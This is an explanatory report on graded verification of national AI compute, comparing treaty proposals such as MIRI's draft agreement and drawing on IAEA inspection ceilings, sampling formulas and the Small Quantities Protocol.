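# Graded verification of AI compute, from self-declaration to continuous on-site monitoring

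## What is a graded verification ladder for AI compute?

A graded verification ladder for AI compute is a set of checks on a country's AI computing capacity that becomes more demanding as that capacity grows. A state with a few hundred AI chips might only file a yearly declaration. A state with millions would file the same declaration and also accept satellite surveillance, visits from international inspectors, inspectors who stay on site, and monitoring devices in or on the chips. The checks let other states detect breaches of what they have all agreed to, such as a limit on the size of any one training run.

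Each kind of check is a *step*, and a *tier* is a class of states subject to the same set of steps. The literature has no ready-made ladder of this kind. The draft AI treaties mostly attach duties to a single cluster or training run, with less emphasis on a state's total compute. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have long matched their effort to the quantity of material, but those materials behave very differently from chips.

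### Why compute, and how to count it

*Compute* means the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, supplied mainly by specialized chips. Chips are easier to verify than the models themselves, which governments worried about dangerous AI would presumably rather inspect. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliable to another party. The most advanced models need enormous numbers of chips, and the board estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Chips are also easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to ship. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer,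 TSMC of Taiwan, so a count could begin at very few factories.

MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, since many data centers never train AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that regards powerful AI as a threat to human survival. It also concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, the same number of chips can produce a more capable model each year. Tracking chips also has a political drawback, since some governments already restrict chip exports to rivals, and those rivals may well suspect that a chip census is a way of tightening the restrictions.

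A *cluster* is a set of AI chips housed or networked together so that they can work on one job. The biggest such jobs are training runs. In *training*, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers using a large body of data, exchanging results constantly, often for weeks. *Inference* is running a finished model to answer users, and it splits into many small jobs. Most chips that do inference can also train, so a state's claim that its chips only serve customers is hard to check by counting chips.

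Two similar-looking units cause a lot of confusion. *FLOP* counts the arithmetic operations in a job, and *FLOP/s* is the rate at which hardware performs them; they relate as kilometers do to kilometers per hour. One *H100-equivalent*, the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A lone H100 at full speed would need some 320 years for that. Ten thousand of them, at a plausible 40% of their peak rate, would need 29 days:

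10^25 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

If a treaty prohibited runs of that size, those 29 days would be the state's *breakout time*, the time it would need to complete a prohibited run with the compute it holds. The 10^25 figure is dated. If the six-month doubling has continued, the equivalent figure at the end of 2026 is more than ten times larger.

### Three questions for every step

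Suppose a government declares 50,000 chips in three data centers, all serving commercial customers. An inspector has to find out whether those data centers hold 50,000 chips of the declared type, whether there is an undeclared fourth data center, and whether the chips are serving customers or training a model.

Nuclear inspectors would recognize the first two as correctness and completeness. A declaration is *correct* if what it lists is accurate, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Correctness concerns *declared compute*, the capacity a state has reported to the verifying body, so someone with access to the site can check it. Completeness concerns *undeclared compute*, and inspecting the three declared buildings will not reveal the fourth. *Workload verification* means checking what a set of chips is computing, as opposed to where the chips are. Wasil and Reed's paper makes a similar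 distinction between unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs.

A ladder makes the second question harder to answer in one respect. If a state's tier depends on its total compute, a state just above a boundary can avoid the next set of checks by leaving some chips out of its declaration. A state could have this motive even if it had no plans for a forbidden training run.

### The five steps

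An annual declaration would list a state's data centers above some minimum size, with their locations, operators, chips and power supply. The verifying body observes nothing directly at this step, but it can compare the declaration with the results of later checks. The United States may soon collect part of this information for domestic purposes. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration proposed a yearly survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers. One megawatt supports very roughly 700 H100s after allowing for the power used by servers and cooling, so the survey would cover quite small sites, though it concerns electricity and would create no treaty obligation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. It describes a cross-check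 that takes little effort, in which a developer gives notice of a large training run and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

Remote sensing can help check whether a declaration is complete. Satellites photograph buildings, cooling equipment and construction work, and infrared sensors detect waste heat from the chips. None of this requires the host's permission, so it counts as *national technical means*, which are satellites, signals intelligence and other monitoring that a state conducts without the other's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. An analyst can estimate a site's power from remote sensing, and its rough capacity from its power, but cannot count the chips or tell what they are computing. A determined state could build underground, pump the heat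 into a lake, hide the facility inside a power plant, or spread its chips over many small sites.

Periodic inspections let inspectors count a site's chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras. MIRI thinks this could start almost immediately with existing technology, provided that states grant access. These inspections mostly help check whether declarations are correct. Inspectors at a chip factory could also learn how many chips left it, and any gap between that number and the sum of all declarations would point to undeclared compute. Workloads are harder to verify because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training or serving users. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors would need chips that keep activity logs to tell the difference. Routine visits also need to be supplemented by *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice inspections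 of sites where a violation is suspected.

Resident inspectors live near a site and work there permanently. They would see deliveries, removals and rewiring as they happen, so a state could no longer rearrange a building between visits. This step has the least AI literature behind it. Wasil and colleagues do not include it among their ten methods, and the closest measure in MIRI's summary is permanently installed cameras. The precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors each lived beside a missile plant in the other's country. Resident inspectors could not tell what the chips are doing by looking at them, so they would still need logs or instruments.

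Hardware-based monitoring supplies those instruments. A chip can answer signals from several servers, and the delays give its approximate location on Earth. Tamper-detecting meters attached to existing equipment can record power use and traffic between chips, which helps because large-scale training requires unusually heavy communication. Some designs go further and have the chips log their work, so that a verifier can re-run a sample of it on hardware both sides trust. This step targets workload verification most directly but is the least ready. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a current chip's secret key and fake its location. The UN board found that experts openly disagreed about whether hardware mechanisms could work between rival states. Some said it could take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

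### How good is a check?

*Detection probability* is the chance that a given measure reveals a given violation within a given time. A figure stated without all three is close to useless. For example, a satellite program with a 90% chance of finding a hidden 100-megawatt campus within a year may have almost no chance of finding a 1-megawatt room in an office block.

The *false alarm rate* is how often a measure signals a violation when none has occurred. It matters because most sites will be innocent. Suppose a verifying body watches 500 lawful sites and wrongly flags 2% of them each year, producing ten false alarms. One further site is cheating, and the body has an 80% chance of catching it. On average, fewer than one alarm in ten will be genuine, yet every alarm leads to a challenge inspection or a diplomatic quarrel. Making the method more sensitive would normally raise both the chance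 of catching the cheating site and the false alarm rate.

Another consideration is *timeliness*, whether the warning comes while it is still useful. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable", where early means before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. Breakout time measures how long inspectors have. On the assumptions used above, a state with 500 H100-equivalents would need about 19 months for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so at least one yearly visit would fall during the run. With 10,000, the run would take 29 days and could easily begin and end between two visits. With 100,000, it would take three days, and inspectors who were not already in the building would arrive too late. These differences in breakout time are the best reason to grade the checks. The calculation assumes that the chips can work together efficiently, and it doesn't cover whether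 a visitor would recognize a forbidden run on sight.

### Inside states or between them

Writers on AI verification borrow freely from nuclear history, but Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that they confuse nonproliferation verification with arms control verification. Nonproliferation verification takes place inside a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a civilian nuclear program is civilian, and its core task is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of material that could go into weapons. Arms control verification takes place between states that have accepted limits on each other's weapons or tests and want to know whether the other side is complying. It has no general form. Verification under the 1987 missile treaty was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban works entirely from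 a distance.

A compute ladder mostly resembles IAEA safeguards. It has a standing body, routine declarations, and inspectors who check largely civilian facilities for forbidden uses. The resemblance weakens toward the top tier, which would cover the states with the most compute, the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either accepting resident inspectors unless the other agrees to do the same, and a reciprocal deal of that kind, with its negotiation over protocols, is arms control. So a ladder probably needs IAEA-style rules for the many states on its lower tiers and something closer to a bilateral treaty for the top one.

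Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been more political than technical, and they expect the same for AI.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No AI agreement with international inspections appears to be in force. The closest documents are declarations of intent. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on September 21, leaders of some twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification", among other tasks. Stanciuc (2026) noted the next day, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain, France and Japan did join the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies,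 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on November 9. The declaration names verification as an area where results are urgent and commits the signatories to common evaluation methods, incident reporting and alerts, but it does not provide for inspectors.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states verify one another's commitments, at the UN Security Council on September 23. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards there, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for international agreements on AI that is safe by design. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary from the same month, comes closest to discussing a compute ladder. It gives a cap on training compute as an example of what an agreement might contain,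 and urges Australia, which has no frontier lab to protect, to develop ways to check it.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on much less. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.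 Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement.

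## Which proposals scale verification with compute?

Several proposals would impose heavier duties for larger amounts of compute. Because these duties mostly depend on the size of a training run or cluster, a small country and a superpower would have the same duties for clusters of the same size. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement from MIRI that aims to halt worldwide progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

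### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Some of its members' duties would depend on the number of operations in a training run, and others on the size of a cluster.

The agreement would require no approval or oversight for training runs below 10^22 FLOP and would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. A state planning a run between those limits would have to report it in advance to the coalition's technical body, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and both would then have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could request copies of the model during training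 and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, since many of those are already publicly available and nobody could recall them.

The cluster rules would apply even to small sets of chips. Any set with more capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. States would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving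 chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

Declared facilities would accept continuous on-site verification. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and re-running declared jobs to check the declarations. If these methods could not give enough assurance about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. None of this would apply to two ordinary eight-chip servers in one building, but adding a third would move a state directly from the bottom of the verification ladder to nearly the top.

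Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 partly to fit the training limits. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where training is prohibited. A higher figure would shorten the time needed for a prohibited run, while a lower one would start to affect hobbyists and be harder to enforce. Enforcement looks difficult even at 16 because small clusters are hard to find.

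The training limits are low too. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI argues for caution because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues also cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now could match one of 9 × 10^24 today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms.

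The draft does vary its checks in other ways. States could declare their largest sites first, for example those above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30, although this would give them more time to hide the smaller ones. The technical body could adapt its methods to each facility. A military data center might get more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, a concession that would presumably benefit the great powers most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different protocols could hurt the agreement if states thought them unfair.

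They also sketch a gradual path to the full agreement. The United States and China would begin with limited declarations, then exchange annual confidential disclosures of data center locations and capacities and notify each other of major training runs. Later they would test ways of verifying chip use before the full agreement took effect. These steps follow much the same order as the ladder, but states would move up as political will grew, regardless of how many chips they had, and the two with the most compute would go first.

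### Who runs the checks

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits on training and the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents as the paper, but has no memory test. The two proposals differ most in who would be in charge. The paper gives control to an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft treaty creates a new agency that answers to a conference of all parties and a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority of that council could order a challenge inspection, whereas the paper's consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block one on its own territory.

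The treaty text and the paper also differ in how medium-sized training runs are approved. In the treaty text, 30 days of silence from the agency counts as consent, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. The paper requires written approval from two rival governments, which would be much harder to get. The treaty text has no list of approved methods. Its agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the paper's technical body would pass that information to the United States and China. So the paper's rough ranking of states by their strength in AI determines who carries out the checks, but doesn't affect who undergoes them.

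### Four sets of thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only four specify thresholds. One is the MIRI agreement, and the others, all from 2025, are a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a worldwide "pause button" on compute, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and an essay by Anthony Aguirre.

| | MIRI agreement | Al Ramiah | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
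|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training run (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Licensed or monitored training run (FLOP) | 10^22 | – | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Prohibited cluster (FLOP/s) | – | – | 10^19 (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^20 (about 100,000 H100s) |
| Licensed or monitored cluster (FLOP/s) | 16 H100s | – | 10^17 (about 100 H100s) | 10^18 (about 1,000 H100s) |
| Illustration: H100s needed to complete a prohibited run in one year | 80 | 800 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

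The conversions to H100s assume 16-bit arithmetic. The last row is an illustration, not a figure from Koopmanschap and Barten, and uses the same 40% of peak speed as the earlier breakout calculation. Under MIRI's more generous assumptions about chip speed, reaching its limit would take 32 H100s instead of 80.

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than the MIRI agreement's. Even that limit may not leave much room. If the largest runs have passed 10^26 FLOP and keep doubling every six months, developers would reach 10^27 in less than two years.

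Dividing a limit on training runs by a limit on clusters gives the minimum time the largest lawful cluster would need to complete a prohibited run. For *A Narrow Path* this is 10^27 ÷ 10^19, or 100 million seconds, a little over three years. For Aguirre it is 10^27 ÷ 10^20, or less than four months. Under *A Narrow Path*, an inspector could learn a good deal just by confirming a cluster's size, since even the largest lawful cluster would need years. Under Aguirre's numbers, the inspector would also have to find out what the chips were doing.

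Domestic laws have used similar triggers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with network connections above 100 gigabits per second. Both relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

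### Packages of measures

The other four proposals in the comparison leave the thresholds open and concentrate on methods. One is the paper by Wasil and colleagues, which covers ten methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices outside them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. The layers are meant to work together, so that a state would have to defeat several to cheat. They apply to the use of thousands of chips over multiple months, but not to smaller activities. Much of the work is the same whatever rule states adopt, such as compulsory testing of new models for help with weapons of mass destruction, because inspectors have to identify which models, data and code the chips used before they can test them.

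*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) surveys a similar range of components, including chip-factory inspections, a register of chip locations, satellites and challenge inspections. It also discusses the challenge of verifying negative claims, such as a state's claim that it has no undeclared data centers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the full version of Scher and Thiergart's paper, is the longest of these catalogs, with up to a hundred measures by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. It examines how the American and Chinese governments could verify a bilateral deal, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. This focus on two countries probably explains why the literature has so little on tiers of states. Both countries would be in the top tier of any graded system, so an agreement between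 them would not need lower tiers.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, covers much more than verification. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could presumably destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. The plan relies on openness for much of the verification that other proposals assign to inspectors, because outsiders who can see how companies train their models can also help enforce the limits.

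*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it describes in detail how to make all compute visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions with that information. A graded verification scheme could easily have the same gap. Somebody would have to assign each state to a tier, hear its objections to the count of its compute, and decide what happens if it refuses the next set of checks.

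### Grading facilities and audits

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, comes closer to using tiers. The work, done during a research sprint in April 2026, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties in the database use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate, and these institutions rely far more on remote monitoring. These figures fit the earlier suggestion that a ladder would need an international body for most states and a reciprocal deal at the top.

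Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty with three layers of verification. First, a global monitoring network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with data that operators volunteer. Second, inspectors would make routine visits to "top-tier facilities", and would also visit a site when the network detected an anomaly or a state asked for a visit. Third, computing anomalies would automatically trigger a right to challenge inspections, without a state having to make an accusation. The paper notes that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect.

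The proposal does not define a top-tier facility, but the tier clearly applies to individual facilities, and a country could have one such site or fifty. Triggering inspections automatically is an appealing way to address a real political problem, though every false alarm would send inspectors to a compliant site before any diplomat had looked at the evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the depth of outside audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors review one system over a few weeks and can query several versions of the model and see limited internal information. The next level lasts months and adds deeper access to the system, extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. At the highest level, verification is continuous, and auditors fully understand the company's systems, hardware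 and governance and look for active deception. This would provide "treaty-grade" confirmation of the risks the company poses.

Of all these schemes, the assurance levels look most like a graded scale, since each level costs more than the last and gives the auditor more confidence. But the levels describe how much assurance somebody wants about a company, which a state's stock of chips does not determine. A treaty could borrow the levels and add its own rule for when each applies.

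*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) also proposes verification at the company level. Leading AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. A state could add up the reports from companies on its territory, but the total would leave out government and university clusters.

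### From clusters to states

None of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison sets a threshold for a state's total compute. The nearest idea may be Belfield's, which Ansari summarizes as four linked institutions: domestic regulation indexed to compute, an international agency modeled on the IAEA, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies. Only the domestic regulation is indexed to compute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two classes by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967, so a treaty modeled on it could have classes without measuring anything. The US government also briefly sorted countries into export tiers that determined how many chips each could buy.

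A state's total compute contains information that cluster sizes don't show. Suppose a country has 1,000 separate clusters of 15 H100-equivalents each. It would have nothing to declare under the MIRI rules, but if it brought its 15,000 H100-equivalents together, it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks. The MIRI draft addresses this by forbidding states to split up clusters to avoid the rules and asking them to watch for chips being brought together. A rule based on the total would put the country under closer scrutiny before anyone moved a chip.

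A low total is informative too, because no cluster can be larger than the total of the state that hosts it. If a country has only 500 H100-equivalents, inspectors need not search it for a cluster of 10,000. But this inference depends on an accurate census of the state's compute, whereas inspectors can apply a limit on cluster size to any cluster they find.

### Uniform rules or state tiers

Uniform rules are fairer, because every government accepts the same duties for the same equipment and none has to sign a document that places it in a lower or more suspect class. They also suit the danger that concerns MIRI, since a superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. And they leave no lightly monitored countries for developers to move to. Lifland observes that the way to get around almost any restriction on AI development is to do the prohibited work on compute that nobody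 effectively monitors. Under tiered rules, an obvious place to do that would be a bottom-tier country with a few hundred spare chips and infrequent inspections.

The main arguments for state tiers are that they would save inspection effort and intrude less on sovereignty. Under the MIRI draft, a country whose only covered cluster is 24 chips at a university would have to accept continuous verification there. That is a lot of foreign supervision for very little compute, and it would leave inspectors less time for the campuses where a large training run could happen. Under a tiered system, the same country could instead submit a yearly declaration and accept an occasional visit. Governments with little stake in advanced AI might be much more willing to join on those terms.

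Which argument is stronger depends heavily on the training limit. A country with 500 H100-equivalents, again running at 40% of peak speed, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months, so under MIRI's limit a yearly visit could easily miss the entire run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take it about 160 years. With a limit that high, a light bottom tier is safe for most countries, and continuous verification of their small clusters would seem to add little.

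The limit probably won't stay high, though. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, a treaty would have to cut its limit by a factor of three each year to keep excluding the same abilities, and the boundary of the bottom tier would have to fall with it. Most countries will also be buying chips, so a state that qualified for light checks one year could need much heavier ones two years later without having done anything unusual.

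A compromise would be to give any site above, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents the same inspections in every country, which preserves equal treatment where the danger is greatest. How often inspectors visited smaller sites and how hard they looked for undeclared ones would depend on the state's total compute. A state would gain less by understating its total, because its largest declared sites would face the same checks either way.

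## How do nuclear and chemical inspections scale with size?

The IAEA scales its inspections according to the amount of uranium and plutonium, measured in kilograms, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for chemicals, measured in kilograms and tonnes. Both mostly look at one facility at a time, much as the AI proposals set limits on clusters. But each also has a rule that applies to a whole state, and those two rules are the nearest precedents for a compute ladder.

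### The IAEA's inspection ceilings

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards agreements modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* (INFCIRC/153). Paragraphs 79 and 80 limit the routine inspection each facility can receive in a year. The limits use a unit called the *effective kilogram*, which gives more weight to material closer to being usable in a bomb. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, which is the combined share of uranium-233 and uranium-235. A tonne of uranium at 90% enrichment counts as 810 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 4%, typical of power-reactor fuel, counts as 1.6.

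A facility with no more than five effective kilograms can receive only one routine inspection a year. Above that, the IAEA's limits are in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the facility for up to eight hours.

| Facility with more than five effective kilograms | Annual ceiling in person-days |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Other facility with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher |
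| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E |

E is the facility's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. The original wording of the square-root rule is "30 × √E man-days of inspection per year", and the text gives the fixed figures as fractions or multiples of a 300-day person-year.

A plant that holds 900 kg of plutonium has a ceiling of 30 × √900 = 900 person-days, or three inspectors working 300 days each. For a plant with 100 kg, the formula alone would give 300 person-days, but the minimum raises the ceiling to 450. The minimum applies to any such plant with up to 225 kg, and it is enough for one inspector to be there every day of the year. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary notes that at plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the permitted effort may in practice allow continuous inspection.

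The limit on inspection time is lower for less sensitive material. A fuel factory that processes 500 tonnes of 4% uranium a year handles 800 effective kilograms, so its limit is 100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 person-days. The limit for a plutonium plant with the same 800 effective kilograms is about 849 person-days.

None of these figures guarantees any inspections. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Within the ceiling, the effort depends on factors such as the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, and how far its nuclear program depends on trade with other states. The IAEA and the state can also agree to change a ceiling if the agency's Board of Governors finds the change reasonable.

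### Less effort per kilogram

The ceiling on inspection effort per effective kilogram is 30√E ÷ E, or 30 ÷ √E, which falls as E rises. It is two person-days per kilogram for a plant with 225 kg of plutonium, one at 900 kg, and half of one at 3,600 kg. From 225 kg upward, where the 450-day minimum no longer matters, quadrupling the material doubles the ceiling on total inspection effort and halves the ceiling per kilogram.

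INFCIRC/153 does not explain why it uses a square root, but part of the reason is probably that much of an inspector's work hardly depends on the quantity of material. Inspectors have to travel to the plant, compare its records with the state's reports, and test the measuring instruments however full the vault is, and one camera can cover ten containers or a hundred.

The ceilings apply to individual facilities, so a state's total stock of material is a poor guide to how much inspection it can receive. One plant with 900 kg of plutonium has a ceiling of 900 person-days. If the state divided the same plutonium equally among four plants, each would have a ceiling of 450, for a total of 1,800. This makes some sense, since four plants have more entrances to monitor, but it means the formula would have to be changed before anyone could use it to assign a state's tier.

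### Quantity, time and confidence

To plan inspections, the IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it needs to detect the loss. It measures the amount in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA's target for detection time is related to *conversion time*, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components if the necessary equipment were ready and tested.

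| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more), not in irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
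| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 glossary. The target detection times come from the 2001 edition and applied to states that the IAEA had not concluded were free of undeclared nuclear material or activity. The IAEA could accept longer times for other states. The one-month goal still appears as official policy in October 2025 slides by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC, 2025), a critic of current safeguards.

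In the first row, a state with plutonium metal might need only ten days to make bomb parts, but the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a month. NPEC concludes that timely detection is impossible in this case. It also considers the significant quantities too large, and its *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives lower outside estimates of the material needed for a weapon. If NPEC is right, a state could divert enough for a bomb while taking less than the amount inspectors plan to detect.

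The 2022 glossary lists three common levels of detection probability for sampling: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). The actual probability can be lower, because an inspector may pick the right container but fail to notice that something is missing from it. The false alarm rate is usually about 1%. These figures apply to declared material and don't measure the chance of finding a secret plant.

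A sampling formula turns the chosen level into a number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number a state would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of concern, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Suppose a plant keeps 400 kg of plutonium in 200 containers of 2 kg each. To obtain 8 kg, the state must empty at least four. Inspectors must check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 containers, to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four. They must check 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

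If the plant grew to 800 containers, the 90% level would require 351 checks, four times as many. The inspection ceiling would only double, from 600 to 1,200 person-days. To keep the same detection probability with half the effort per container, inspectors would have to work faster or measure less. Seals and cameras help a great deal, because inspectors may not need to remeasure a container if they can show that nobody has opened it.

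### The exemption for small holdings

The Small Quantities Protocol is the closest the nuclear system comes to a bottom tier. It suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures for states with very little nuclear material. To qualify, a state must keep its total holdings below the limits in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, which include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. Under the original 1974 text, the state also could not have nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor or fuel plant.

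Under the original protocol, a state had to report its imports and exports of nuclear material each year and supply design information before putting nuclear material into a facility. It did not have to provide an initial inventory, accept the designation of inspectors or let them in. The IAEA therefore had no independent way to confirm that the state was below the limits that justified the exemption.

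In September 2005, the Board of Governors recognized this as a weakness in the safeguards system. It kept the protocol but revised the text. States with the revised version must give the IAEA an initial report on all their nuclear material and allow inspections. They lose eligibility for it as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, whereas a state with the original version could plan and build one first.

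Replacing the old protocols has been slow because each state has to agree to the change. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 86 states had the revised version on June 30, 2025, and 13 still had the original, nearly twenty years after the board's decision. Five states had switched during the previous year, and Saudi Arabia had given up its original protocol altogether. The agency says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for states that keep the old text. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states for 2024, and that the other 15 all had original protocols.

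A graded system for verifying compute could easily repeat the 1974 mistake by letting a country with a few hundred chips file a short declaration and receive no visits, because inspecting it would seem a waste of effort. The declaration would then be the only evidence that the country belonged in the bottom tier. The verifying body would need a right of access from the start, even if it seldom used it. The bottom tier might also include many countries. Of the 191 states with IAEA safeguards agreements, 99, or just over half, have either version of the protocol.

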